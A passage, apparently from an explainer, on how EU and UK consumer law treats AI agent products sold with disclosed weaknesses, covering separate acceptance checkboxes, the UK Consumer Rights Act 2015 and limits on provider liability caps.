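A valid acceptance would stop the user from demanding a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract merely because the agent has this weakness. It wouldn't cover a specific flaw like the one in Claude Cowork, which would need its own sentence and checkbox. It also can't override data protection law or the EU's rules on defective products.

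Mantrov and colleagues favour a separate box for each shortfall, because people would treat one long list like any other set of terms. That works for two or three boxes, but a dozen would bring back approval fatigue. They also cite the objection that clear information helps little when customers have no better product to switch to.

### The UK equivalent

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality, and a trader can't exclude that duty. But the duty doesn't cover a fault that the trader specifically drew to the consumer's attention before the contract was made. The Act therefore requires specific notice, as Article 8(5) does, but not separate acceptance. The screen above would probably be enough even without its box, but a general warning in the terms of service would not.

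If a court treats a cloud agent as a service, the provider must use reasonable care and skill. The provider can limit its liability for breaking that duty, but not to less than the price of the service. Anthropic's liability cap for British users could fall below that price for someone who paid for a year in advance, because it counts only payments from the previous six months. Under the company's terms, the cap doesn't apply where the law forbids it. Any limit must also pass a fairness test much like the EU's.

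Under the Act, a consumer also doesn't voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about a term that would exclude or restrict a trader's liability for negligence. A British provider that carelessly left a flaw open therefore couldn't defend itself simply by showing that the user had clicked to accept the terms.
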